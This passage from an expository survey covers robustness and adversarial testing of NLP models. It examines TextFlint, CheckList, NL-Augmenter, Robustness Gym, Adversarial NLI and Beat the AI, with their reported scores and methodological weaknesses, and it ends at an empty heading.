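Combining changes generally lowers scores by less than the sum of their separate effects. In named entity recognition, unfamiliar names lowered the ten models' scores by an average of 26.7 points and misspellings by 13.6, but the two together lowered them by 32.2. Gui and colleagues cite one model, TENER, whose combined loss exceeded the sum. However, the paper elsewhere reports a different loss for TENER on unfamiliar names, and with that figure the combined loss would be smaller than the sum.

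### Training on the rewritten texts

Gui and colleagues also trained aspect-sentiment models on TextFlint's output, and report that this significantly improved performance on the rewritten restaurant reviews. Average accuracy on RevTgt rose from 30.0% to 45.0%, though the training appears to have failed completely for some models.

The evidence is in a second score, macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for positive, negative and neutral labels. Suppose a model answers "positive" to everything and a share *a* of the labels really are positive. Its precision for that label is *a*, its recall is 1, and its F1 on the other two labels is zero, so

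macro-F1 = (1/3) × 2*a* / (1 + *a*)

After training, BERT's accuracy was 76.26% on AddDiff, a rule that adds remarks about other aspects but keeps the label. Putting *a* = 0.7626 into the formula gives a macro-F1 of 28.84%, which matches the paper. BERT's scores on RevTgt and RevNon also fit the formula, and so do the scores of two other models, MemNet and MGAN, so all three had evidently learned to give every review the same answer.

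The training did help some models. A version of BERT that also takes the aspect's name as input improved on all three rewritten sets, from 64.9% to 72.6% on RevTgt.

MGAN's scores also show a weakness in RevTgt as a test. MGAN got 76.3% right by always answering "negative", which was better than any of the ten models had scored before the extra training. Most of the original reviews were favourable, so reversing them made the test set mostly negative. Part of the fall to 31.2% may therefore reflect the models' tendency to answer "positive", as well as a failure to connect opinions with the right food.

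### Reusing the tests on later models

Because the rewritten sets are fixed, researchers can use them to test newer models. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) ran 66 TextFlint transformations on about 116,000 test items from 21 datasets. The GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003, given three worked examples in its prompt, scored an F1 of 89.6 on ordinary SQuAD questions and 68.0 when AddSentDiverse added distracting sentences. BERT had fallen from 87.1 to 32.5 on the same test. Another study, *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023), took 16 of its 21 datasets from TextFlint.

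The wording of the prompt could matter as much as the transformation. Without worked examples, text-davinci-003's average F1 fell 11 points, from 66.8 to 55.6, but its score on the unaltered questions already varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 10 points. On long film reviews, it often answered "neutral" when the test allowed only "positive" or "negative", which is weak evidence of how a model handles altered text.

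### Do people accept the new texts?

Gui and colleagues had people rate samples from every TextFlint transformation. For each transformation in each task, they drew 100 random pairs of original and rewritten texts, about 50,000 texts in all. Three native speakers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, rated the texts from 1 to 5 for plausibility (whether the text is natural and makes sense) and for grammaticality. *TextFlint* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the shorter conference version, gives a total of 100,000 texts, including ones altered by several transformations at once.

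Average ratings fell only slightly, from 3.85 to 3.79 for plausibility and from 3.95 to 3.83 for grammaticality. The largest drop in grammaticality was 1.03 points, for restaurant reviews with simulated scanning errors. Wang, Liu and colleagues give 0.48 as the largest drop in plausibility, but in their table, joining unrelated news texts lowered it by 0.60, from 4.14 to 3.54.

By these ratings, most of the rewritten texts read about as well as the originals. But the originals did not rate especially highly. Even the question-answering passages, which come from Wikipedia, got only about 3.4 for plausibility, so the raters may not have been very sensitive to quality.

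The ratings also don't show that the labels are correct, because nobody asked the raters about labels. When a rule replaced words in restaurant reviews with their antonyms, plausibility barely changed (4.09 before and 4.03 after), which is expected because "the soup was cold" is as believable as "the soup was hot". In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, people labeled the reviews that TextAttack's recipes had altered. TextFlint's evaluation was far larger but did not include that test, so the validity of its 6,903 datasets remains uncertain.

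### Other sources of rules

TextFlint's developers wrote most of its rules themselves, using a linguistics textbook as a guide. CheckList (Ribeiro, Wu et al., 2020, *Beyond Accuracy*) instead helps users write their own rules. NL-Augmenter (Dhole, Gangal et al., 2021) collected rules from more than a hundred researchers, and Robustness Gym (Goel, Rajani et al., 2021) mostly brings together tests from existing tools.

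| Suite | Who writes the rules | What a user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| TextFlint | its developers | choose transformations |
| CheckList | each user | write templates and expected answers |
| NL-Augmenter | volunteer researchers | choose rules that suit the task |
| Robustness Gym | developers of other tools, and users | choose tests, or write code for new ones |

### CheckList: templates written by users

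CheckList users first consider what a model should be able to do, such as handle negation, names, typos or the order of events. For each ability, they can write three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple new examples with known answers. An invariance test changes an existing text in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about an airline. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. Invariance and directional tests can use unlabelled texts because they only compare a model's answers before and after the change.

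In CheckList, a user can write many examples at once by filling a template with lists of words. For example, the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}" produces sentences like "I didn't love the food". With 5 negations, 10 positive verbs and 20 things, it produces 1,000 sentences, and the user can label them all negative at once. RoBERTa can suggest words for the lists, and the user removes any that don't fit.

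Google's commercial sentiment system failed on 54.2% of simple negated sentences like "The food is not poor". When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the time. A fine-tuned BERT failed on 84.8% of these sentences, although it was 91.5% accurate on the film reviews in its ordinary test set that contained a negation. Those reviews presumably contained other clues to their sentiment.

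Ribeiro and colleagues also measured how much CheckList helps people find bugs. They gave 18 people with some experience in the field two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received a list of abilities to test, and six received both the list and the template tool.

| Average per person | Unaided | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
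| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounted for most of the increase in bugs found. People who had only the list wrote about 50 examples each and found 5.5 bugs on average. Adding templates raised the number of examples to roughly 2,700 but found less than one extra bug per person. With six people in each group, even that small gain is uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues note that people without templates sometimes tested the right ability but missed a bug because their examples lacked variety. Still, new ideas for tests evidently helped far more than extra examples of old ones, and the number of examples in an automatic suite is a poor measure of how much it tests.

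CheckList also helped people who knew their model well. In a session of about five hours, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment system thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs that its existing tests had missed. Some of the team's ideas were new to CheckList's developers, such as testing hashtags that run words together ("#IHateYou").

Later suites added more rules. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists changes and their expected effects. For example, reversing the case of every letter should not change a text's sentiment, while replacing a full stop with an exclamation mark should strengthen it. *FLUKE* (2025) adds dialect changes, including rewriting sentences in Singlish, and *perturber* (2026) offers typos, contractions and similar edits as an online service for testing large language models.

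### NL-Augmenter: rules contributed by researchers

NL-Augmenter's organisers offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone who submitted a working rule as Python code. They received 117 transformations and 23 filters, which select subsets of the data. The collection is probably more varied than one team would have produced. Its rules convert units of measurement, switch between British and American spelling, swap letters for similar-looking ones and reorder sentences in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*. Each submission had to include test cases, and contributors reviewed one another's code.

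Contributors also tagged their rules by hand, for instance by whether a rule always preserves meaning. Dhole and colleagues used these tags to analyse how much the rules lowered the scores of four models. Surprisingly, rules tagged as "always" preserving meaning lowered the score of a RoBERTa model for NLI by an average of 11.2 points, compared with 4.8 for rules tagged as "possibly" changing it. Either the model was relying on surface features of the text, or the tags were unreliable. Dhole and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call their analysis shallow.

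Some of the averages are also unreliable. Changes to characters lowered the same model's score by 31 points, compared with 4.4 for changes to words, but the first figure comes from a single transformation and the second from 30. One transformation apparently lowered a sentiment model's score by 94 points while altering 0% of the sentences. This must be an error, and peer review of the code had not caught it.

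### Robustness Gym: one interface for four kinds of test

Robustness Gym was designed to save people from having to connect several incompatible tools. It treats every test as a "slice", a set of examples used to score a model, and supports four ways to make one. For film reviews, a subpopulation could consist of reviews under 50 words, and a transformation could replace words with synonyms. An attack could add "aaaabbbb" to the end of each review because that string makes the model fail. An evaluation set could contain new reviews written in the style of a newspaper columnist.

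The four kinds need different resources. Testing on a subpopulation can reuse answers the model has already given, so it needs almost no computing, though someone may have to write a rule to select the subpopulation. An attack takes a lot of computing but little human work. New evaluation sets take the most human work.

Goel and colleagues tried the toolkit with a member of the Salesforce team behind a commercial sentiment system. In three hours they tested the system on 172 subpopulations, four transformations and one public dataset. It did significantly worse, by up to 18%, on 12 of the subpopulations, mostly those covering particular topics. Typos and paraphrases lowered its performance by 6%.

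If each of the 172 slices had a 5% chance of looking weak by luck alone, about nine would do so. An 18% drop on a large slice is probably real, but a team should confirm smaller drops on new data before trying to fix them. The session was also fast partly because one of the toolkit's developers ran all the experiments.

### The human work that remains

Automatic suites still need people to write rules, decide which tasks each rule suits and check the output. Most of this work does not grow with the size of the test set, so a checked rule can rewrite a million texts for little more than the cost of computing. Those texts provide less evidence about a model than a million independent ones would, because they share the same rule and often the same originals.

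Automatically transformed texts still take a lot of human labour to check. If three people rated each of TextFlint's 50,000 sampled texts for both plausibility and grammar, they gave about 300,000 ratings. Most of that work came from the large number of rule and task combinations. A team with one task and ten rules could check 100 text pairs per rule, or 1,000 in all, and could ask whether the recorded label is still right, which is more useful to know than plausibility or grammar.

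Checking 100 rewritten texts is enough to identify a bad rule but not to confirm that a rule is very good. If readers find 5 wrong labels among the 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. RevTgt lowered models' scores by an average of 56 points, and even an 11% error rate would explain little of that drop. For a synonym rule that lowers scores by 6 points, wrong labels could explain the whole drop.

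## Adversarial NLI: people write sentences until the model gets one wrong

A rule in TextFlint or CheckList tests for a weakness that someone has already thought of. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) uses model-in-the-loop collection, in which paid writers search for weaknesses by writing sentences until the target model gets one wrong. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected about 169,000 examples in three rounds, each against a stronger model. They hoped the test would last longer than GLUE, and that they could add another round if it didn't.

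### One round, step by step

A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk receives a passage and one of the three NLI labels, then writes a hypothesis, a second sentence for which that label is correct. The instructions use everyday words for the labels: the hypothesis should be "definitely correct" given the passage (entailment), "definitely incorrect" (contradiction) or neither (neutral).

The target model labels the hypothesis immediately, and the worker sees the probability it gave each label. If the model was right, the worker can judge from the probabilities how close the attempt came, then write another hypothesis for the same passage. The job ends when the model answers wrongly or the worker reaches the limit of 5 tries in round 1 or 10 in later rounds. A worker who succeeds also explains why the model might have failed.

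When the model's answer differs from the writer's, the writer may be wrong, so at least two other workers label the example. If both agree with the writer, the example counts as a verified model error. If only one does, a third worker decides. If both verifiers agree on a different label, they overrule the writer, and the researchers discard examples on which nobody agrees. Writers earn a bonus for each verified error, and pay rises from round to round as the models become harder to fool.

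In an example from round 2, the passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The writer had to produce a contradiction and submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model predicted "entailment", perhaps because the passage contains nearly all of those words. The writer explained that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat "but NOT ranged". One verifier chose contradiction, another chose neutral, and a third settled it as a contradiction. Neutral was defensible, since the passage doesn't strictly rule out throwing a melee weapon.

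Nie and colleagues trained a new target model for each round. In round 1 it was a large BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In round 2 it was RoBERTa, trained on the same data plus the round 1 examples and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset recast as NLI. They trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers couldn't fool the model by exploiting a quirk of a single copy. For round 3 they added the round 2 examples to the training data.

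### Why round 3 looks easier than round 2

The *verified model error rate* is the share of all the submitted hypotheses that the model got wrong and whose label other people confirmed.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, more training | same as round 3 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 | 19,920 |
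| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Model errors before checking | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Verified model error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Mean tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean seconds per verified example | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |

*Each round also has a development set, used for tuning, of the same size as its test set.*

Writers fooled the round 3 model slightly more often than the round 2 model, and in less time, even though the later model had more training. Rounds 1 and 2 used only Wikipedia passages, while round 3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to instructions. The adversarial examples in the round 3 model's training data were all about Wikipedia passages, so it was probably easier to fool on unfamiliar kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, the verified error rate fell to 6.92% and writers needed an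 extra try on average.

The times support this account less clearly. A verified example from Wikipedia took 337 seconds in round 3, slightly less than in round 2, so writers must have worked faster on each try. The jump in tries between rounds 1 and 2 also exaggerates the model's improvement, because round 1 writers had to stop after five.

Checking the labels became more important as the models improved. Verifiers confirmed 62% of the apparent model errors in round 1 but only about 49% in rounds 2 and 3. The share of submissions with an unconfirmed error hardly changed, from 11% in round 1 to 9% in rounds 2 and 3, while the share with a confirmed error fell by more than half. Writers make mistakes at much the same rate whatever model they face, so as models improve, the writers' mistakes account for a larger share of the disagreements. Without the verifiers, about half of the test items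 in the later rounds would have had doubtful labels.

### What goes into the training and test sets

The test and development sets contain only verified errors. The training sets also contain the hypotheses that the model labelled correctly and those whose label the verifiers changed. Test items have to be hard and have reliable labels, and nobody checked the items that the model got right. Unchecked examples are still useful for training because their labels are usually correct and their writers were trying to make them difficult. These examples made up more than four-fifths of the submissions in the later rounds.

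Most of ANLI's training examples therefore did not fool the target model, and the published rates imply that only about 6 or 7% are verified errors. These seem to be the most useful part of the data. When Nie and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of verified errors and unverified examples, the verified errors helped much more, especially in the later rounds.

Some writers' examples appear only in the test sets, to show how much a model learns writers' habits instead of the task. If a writer always marks a contradiction with the same phrase, for example, a model trained on that writer's examples can learn to rely on the phrase. The figures from Nie and colleagues show a modest effect, though they call it negligible. After training on ANLI and the other datasets, RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on the examples by writers not in its training data. Before any training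 on ANLI, the two scores were almost equal (31.1% and 31.4%), so those writers' examples were not harder to begin with. A few points of the improvement evidently came from learning writers' habits.

### How the first models scored

The table gives accuracy on each round's test set. Guessing would score about 33%.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: SNLI and MultiNLI (target in round 1) | **0.0** | 28.9 | 28.8 |
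| RoBERTa: the same, FEVER and round 1 (target in round 2) | 68.7 | **19.3** | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa: the same and round 2 (target in round 3) | 71.2 | 44.3 | **20.4** |
| BERT: all the data | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet: all the data | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa: all the data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| RoBERTa: all the data, hypotheses only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

*Bold marks a target model's score on its own round.*

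BERT scores zero on round 1 because the test set contains only sentences that this model got wrong. The RoBERTa targets scored about 20% rather than zero because each test item had fooled one copy of the model, and another copy might get it right. These scores are still well below chance, so the writers had mostly found weaknesses that the copies shared. Many round 1 examples also fooled a different model. RoBERTa trained on the same data as BERT scored about 91% on MultiNLI but only 47.6% on round 1.

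XLNet, another pretrained model of the time, did better than RoBERTa on the two rounds in which people wrote sentences to fool RoBERTa, and worse on round 1. This supports the objection that such a test is unfair to the model it targets.

The last row checks for shortcuts. A model given only the hypothesis has no passage to compare it with, so any score above chance must come from clues in the wording. Clues from older datasets did not help on ANLI, where RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses alone scored 29–33%. Hypotheses containing those clues would rarely have fooled a target model trained on the same datasets. But ANLI has clues of its own. After training on ANLI's hypotheses without the passages, RoBERTa scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, within three points of the model that was given the passages. Nie and colleagues take this as evidence of how hard the test is.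 It also means that most of RoBERTa's gain over guessing in those rounds could have come from the wording of the hypotheses.

Training on ANLI improved RoBERTa's accuracy on some automatically generated "stress tests". Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on one set of antonyms. Scores on the negation and word-overlap tests hardly changed, although Nie and colleagues list both among the areas where ANLI helped. Accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI also stayed about the same.

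### What kinds of sentence fooled the models

In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had an expert in linguistics and NLI tag all 3,200 development examples with the kinds of reasoning each required. The work took several hundred hours. A second expert tagged 200 of the examples and agreed with the first on 92% of decisions about broad categories and 75% about finer ones. An example can have several tags, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

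| Category | What a reader has to do | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | use outside knowledge or judge what is likely | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Numerical | work out dates, ages or counts | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | handle negation, comparisons, idioms or "and" and "or" | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Tricky | notice wordplay, word order or what a speaker implies | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
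| Reference | work out whom or what a name or pronoun refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Label error | (the expert rejects the recorded label) | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |

The share of examples that needed numerical reasoning fell mostly because round 3 added kinds of text other than Wikipedia. Wikipedia articles often open with dates, and 39.7% of the examples based on them needed numerical reasoning, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for instructions and 3.5% for fiction. Williams and colleagues suggest that the much smaller drop between rounds 1 and 2 happened because the models learned about numbers in round 1, so writers had to try something else.

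The finding that Wikipedia was the easiest genre for the round 3 model has a similar problem. That model gave the right label an average probability of 0.55 on Wikipedia examples and 0.22–0.26 on the rest. But the Wikipedia figure appears to include examples from rounds 1 and 2, which writers had aimed at earlier models and some of which resembled this model's training data. The comparison between categories is more useful. Across all the models tested, examples that depended on reference were the hardest, followed by those classed as tricky and those that needed outside knowledge.

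The expert rejected only 2–3% of the recorded labels. In one such case, the recorded label for "limbo is a type of dance" was "neutral", although the passage was about how to limbo. About another 3% of examples were ambiguous. For word-swapping attacks on reviews, readers rejected far more of the recorded labels, between 12% and 45% depending on the attack. One expert's judgement and a crowd's votes are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to be explained by that alone.

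A few labels were correct when written but have since become wrong. One passage mentions two horror films called *Toolbox Murders*, from 1978 and 2004, and the hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The correct label in 2019 was entailment, but a model that uses today's date should give a different label.

### Where newer models stand

GPT-3 did little better than chance on ANLI in 2020, and for some years afterwards developers rarely reported ANLI scores. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Even the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, scored no higher than 70% on ANLI round 3, the hardest of the five NLI tests in the study. On some of the others, the best models reached 80–90%.

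*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports average scores over the three rounds. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, scored 77.9% on a sample of the items. Among models that answered directly, Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.2%, GPT-4o 71.4%, Mistral Large 3 63.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with its reasoning switched off, 57.7%. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on ANLI in 2019, scored 56.1%, only 1.6 points below DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is seven years newer. Round 3 is also difficult for smaller models. In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six open models with about 4 to 30 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, their macro-F1 on this round ranged from 45.5 to 61.5. The best score with examples was 66.8.

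These studies did not test the strongest current models, which may well do better. Individual verifiers chose the writer's label only 84–86% of the time, so the best score, 78%, may not be far below that of a typical careful reader.

ANLI has also kept some of its resistance to shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed every noun from the test items, which leaves many of them impossible for a person to answer, and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

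*R* = 100 × (*s*_changed − *c*) / (*s*_original − *c*)

Here *s* is the model's score and *c* is the score from guessing. RoBERTa's *R* on ANLI was 24, meaning it kept 24% of its advantage over guessing as its score fell from 56.1% to about 39%. On MultiNLI, a RoBERTa model kept 72%. The other models that answered directly also kept more of their advantage on MultiNLI (36–70%) than on ANLI (14–29%). Only Grok kept similar shares on both (43% and 38%).

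Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the newer scores. A search of the OLMo models' public training data found text from over 70% of the Wikipedia passages in rounds 1 and 2, but only 1–4% of the longer hypotheses. A passage doesn't reveal the answer without its hypothesis. Madaan and colleagues found no clear sign of inflated scores either.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Three rounds are too few to tell whether this kind of collection keeps producing useful training data, or whether people could have gathered equally good data without a model. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, which was feasible because they used only ten passages, taken from old books. They also reduced the task to two labels, entailed or not.

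The researchers ran three versions in parallel, each with different workers. In the first, people wrote hypotheses without seeing a model. In the second, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout. In the third, the researchers retrained the model after every round, which took about a day. Each version produced 550 hypotheses a round and 11,000 in all. At least three other workers labelled each hypothesis, and the researchers kept it only if all three agreed or, after a disagreement, if four out of five did.

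To compare the results, eight researchers wrote 1,000 test hypotheses about the same ten passages, without a model to fool. Workers then labelled them, and the team removed 21 because too few workers chose the intended answer. Individual workers were right on 93.2% of the rest.

Ordinary writing gave the best training data over the first four rounds. Its benefits then levelled off, and data written against the updated model became more useful. By round 20, a model trained on that data made 26% fewer errors than one trained on ordinary data. Its accuracy was 84.4%, which implies about 79% for ordinary data and is still well below the human score. Data written against the fixed model gave a result between the two.

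| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that passed the check | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy from the hypothesis alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of a different model (ALBERT) after training on the data | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The hypotheses written against the updated model were longer and more varied, and their structure grew more complex over the rounds. Hypotheses written against either model had fewer clues to the correct label in their wording. The advantage also held for ALBERT, which no writer had tried to fool, but it shrank to under three points.

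The first row bears on whether human-written attacks are valid. Workers rejected 37% of the hypotheses written to fool the updated model and 30% of those written with no model. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from asking a crowd to write NLI examples, and trying to fool a model adds only a little.

Each example written against the updated model cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because it took longer to write and check, so 20 adversarial rounds cost about as much as 40 ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues still judge the adversarial data the better purchase, because ordinary data had almost stopped helping. This holds only for a team with a large budget. A team that can pay for only a few rounds would do better to collect ordinary examples, written without a model.

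It also depends on what the model is for. The test hypotheses were about the same ten passages as the training data, and people wrote them to be challenging, which probably favoured models trained on difficult sentences. Training on any of the three kinds of data barely changed RoBERTa's performance on MultiNLI or on HANS, an automatically generated test that detects whether models rely on words shared by the premise and hypothesis.

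## Beat the AI: questions written against three reading models

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) studied how much the strength of the target model matters by running the same collection three times and changing only the target model. The passages always came from SQuAD, and the rules and pay stayed the same. ANLI's results can't isolate this effect because each new round changed the target model and its training data together, and round 3 also changed the passages.

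The three target models were BiDAF, a network from before BERT, and the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD's ordinary questions. The set of questions written against each model had 10,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. The full dataset of 36,000 questions, called AdversarialQA, cost about $27,000.

### How a writer beats the model

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read a passage, typed a question and highlighted the answer. As in ANLI, the model answered immediately, but here only the questions it got wrong went into the dataset. Each task paid $2 for up to five questions that beat the model. Of the 1,386 people who completed the training exercise, 752 qualified, and the researchers later removed 99 of them for writing poor questions.

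To decide who won, the program calculates the word-overlap F1 between the worker's answer and the model's. The model wins if the score is above 40%, and otherwise the worker wins. The 40% threshold allows for small differences in wording. For example, if the worker highlights "New York" and the model returns "New York City", the F1 is 80% and the model wins.

NLP-progress' *Question answering* reproduces a question written against BiDAF about a letter in which Martin Luther wrote to Wenceslaus Link that "the Lord has plunged me into marriage". The question is "In a letter who did Luther credit for his union with Katharina?" and the recorded answer is "the Lord". If a model returned "Wenceslaus Link", a name that appears next to the mention of writing, its answer would share no words with the recorded one, so the F1 would be zero and the human would win.

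A model can also lose by returning too much text. If the recorded answer has *k* words and the model returns *n* words that include all of them, precision is *k*/*n* and recall is 1, so

F1 = 2*k* / (*k* + *n*)

This is above 40% only if *n* is less than 4*k*. SQuAD's scoring ignores articles, so "the Lord has plunged" has three words and would count as a win for the model, while "the Lord has plunged me" has four and would not. Scores this close to 40% must have been rare, because each target model's average F1 on its own test questions was 5–6%.

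### What changed as the target model improved

| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions | 77.5 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Attempts that beat the model | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Mean time per task | 552 s | 722 s | 686 s |
| Winning questions that other people could answer | 87.95% | 85.41% | 82.63% |
| Human F1 on the test questions | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

RoBERTa falls 6.4 points short of a perfect score on ordinary SQuAD questions and BiDAF falls 22.5 points short, yet writers beat RoBERTa only about a quarter less often than BiDAF. A high SQuAD score evidently gave little protection against a person looking for mistakes. Tasks took longer with BERT than with BiDAF, but slightly less time with RoBERTa than with BERT, so a stronger model did not always mean a longer task.

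The last two rows come from a separate check, in which at least three other workers answered each development and test question. Bartolo and colleagues counted a question as answerable if any one of three gave a matching answer, and discarded the rest. For human F1, they compared the writer's answer with that of one of these workers, chosen at random.

### Harder, or less clear?

People did worse on the questions that beat stronger models, which could mean those questions were harder or just less clear. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge the two are difficult to separate, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

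Unanswerable questions made up 12% of the wins against BiDAF and 17% of the wins against RoBERTa. But writers also won less often against RoBERTa. As a share of all attempts, unanswerable wins hardly changed:

- BiDAF: 59.4% × 12.05% = 7.2%
- BERT: 47.1% × 14.59% = 6.9%
- RoBERTa: 44.0% × 17.37% = 7.6%

Writers seem to have produced unclear questions at about the same rate whichever model they faced, as ANLI's writers did. But the share of attempts that beat the model with an answerable question fell from about 52% to 36%.

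Some unclear questions must have survived the check, because a question needed only one matching answer out of three to pass. If only 30% of readers would give the writer's answer to a vague question, it still passes with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 66%. The AdversarialQA website shows some doubtful examples. One question, about a new constitution for Kenya, calls it "a radical divergence from the previous set of guidelines". Another mistakenly begins "Of the two countries that produce soybeans", although its passage says only that Brazil is the second-largest producer after the United States. A reader can still guess the intended answer, Brazil.

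However, most of the questions seem to be harder but still fair. Bartolo and colleagues labelled 100 questions from each dataset by the kind of reading they required. In the SQuAD sample, the passage gave the answer in almost the same words as the question 57% of the time, compared with 8% for the questions written against BiDAF. Questions that needed outside knowledge or several steps of inference became more common as the target model grew stronger. One example is "Is Warsaw closer to the Baltic Sea or Berlin, Germany?" The question is clear, but answering it requires comparing the two distances given in the passage, 260 km and 523 km, rather than matching words.

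The scoring also understates human performance. A person loses points for highlighting a few words more or fewer than the question writer did, and the average answer grew from 2.9 words in the BiDAF set to 3.2 in the RoBERTa set. RoBERTa's F1 on SQuAD is about 7 points lower when only one recorded answer counts instead of several.

Vague questions don't seem to explain most of the models' failures, because people did much better on the same questions. On the questions written to beat RoBERTa, people scored 73.7 F1, while RoBERTa trained only on SQuAD scored 26.7.

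### Does the same model fail again after retraining?

A question that beats one copy of a model may not beat another, as with ANLI's RoBERTa copies. To measure how often this happens, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each target model ten times on the same data, with different random starting values and a different order of examples, and tested each retrained copy on the questions written to beat the original.

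| Model | Original: exact match | Retrained: exact match | Retrained: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 0.0 | 11.6 | 21.3 |
| BERT | 0.0 | 18.9 | 29.4 |
| RoBERTa | 0.0 | 16.1 | 26.7 |

The retrained copies still missed the exact answer to more than 80% of the questions, so writers had mostly found weaknesses that belong to the type of model and its training data. But the rise from 0% to 19% is large enough to be mistaken for progress. A new model that scores 15% on such a test may be no better than the old one, so its developers should compare it with a retrained copy of the old model instead of the original's score of zero. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several copies of the target model during collection, as Nie and colleagues did for the later rounds of ANLI.

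### Learning from questions that beat a weaker model

The table below shows how RoBERTa performed after training on 10,000 questions of each kind. The last two columns show results on datasets from outside the project. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google. DROP's questions often require comparing or counting, and their writers also had to come up with questions that a BiDAF model answered incorrectly.

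| RoBERTa's training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | Natural Questions | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 62.8 | 39.4 |
| Against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 | 66.9 | 55.4 |
| Against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 | 63.6 | 52.6 |
| Against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 | 61.6 | 51.2 |

*All scores are F1, averaged over ten training runs.*

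Training RoBERTa on questions written to beat BiDAF raised its score on questions written to beat RoBERTa from 22.1 to 39.9. Training it instead on questions written to beat RoBERTa raised the score to 41.0, a difference no larger than the normal variation between training runs. Data collected against an outdated model can therefore still help train a newer one. The BiDAF questions were also the best training data for four of the other five tests, and they lowered RoBERTa's SQuAD score by less than 3 points, compared with more than 10 for the RoBERTa questions.

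That loss disappeared when RoBERTa trained on all of SQuAD as well. Its F1 on SQuAD was 86.3 without adversarial questions and between 86.5 and 86.7 with them. Adding the questions written against RoBERTa now gave the highest score on the RoBERTa test (45.9, compared with 42.4 for the BiDAF questions). Bartolo and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on the RoBERTa questions fits their peculiarities too closely, and that ordinary questions correct for this.

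BiDAF learned little from any of this data. After training on questions it had answered incorrectly, it scored 11.6 on new questions of the same kind and 20.9 instead of 54.3 on SQuAD.

Questions written against an older model stop being a hard test sooner than they stop being useful as training data. Trained on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa scored 74.1 on the questions written against BiDAF, close to the human 78.5, but only 52.7 on those written against RoBERTa, 21 points below people. BERT, trained the same way, scored slightly higher than RoBERTa on the questions written against RoBERTa and lower on those written against BERT. Such a test is a little unfair to the model it targets, as with XLNet on ANLI.

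### A randomised study

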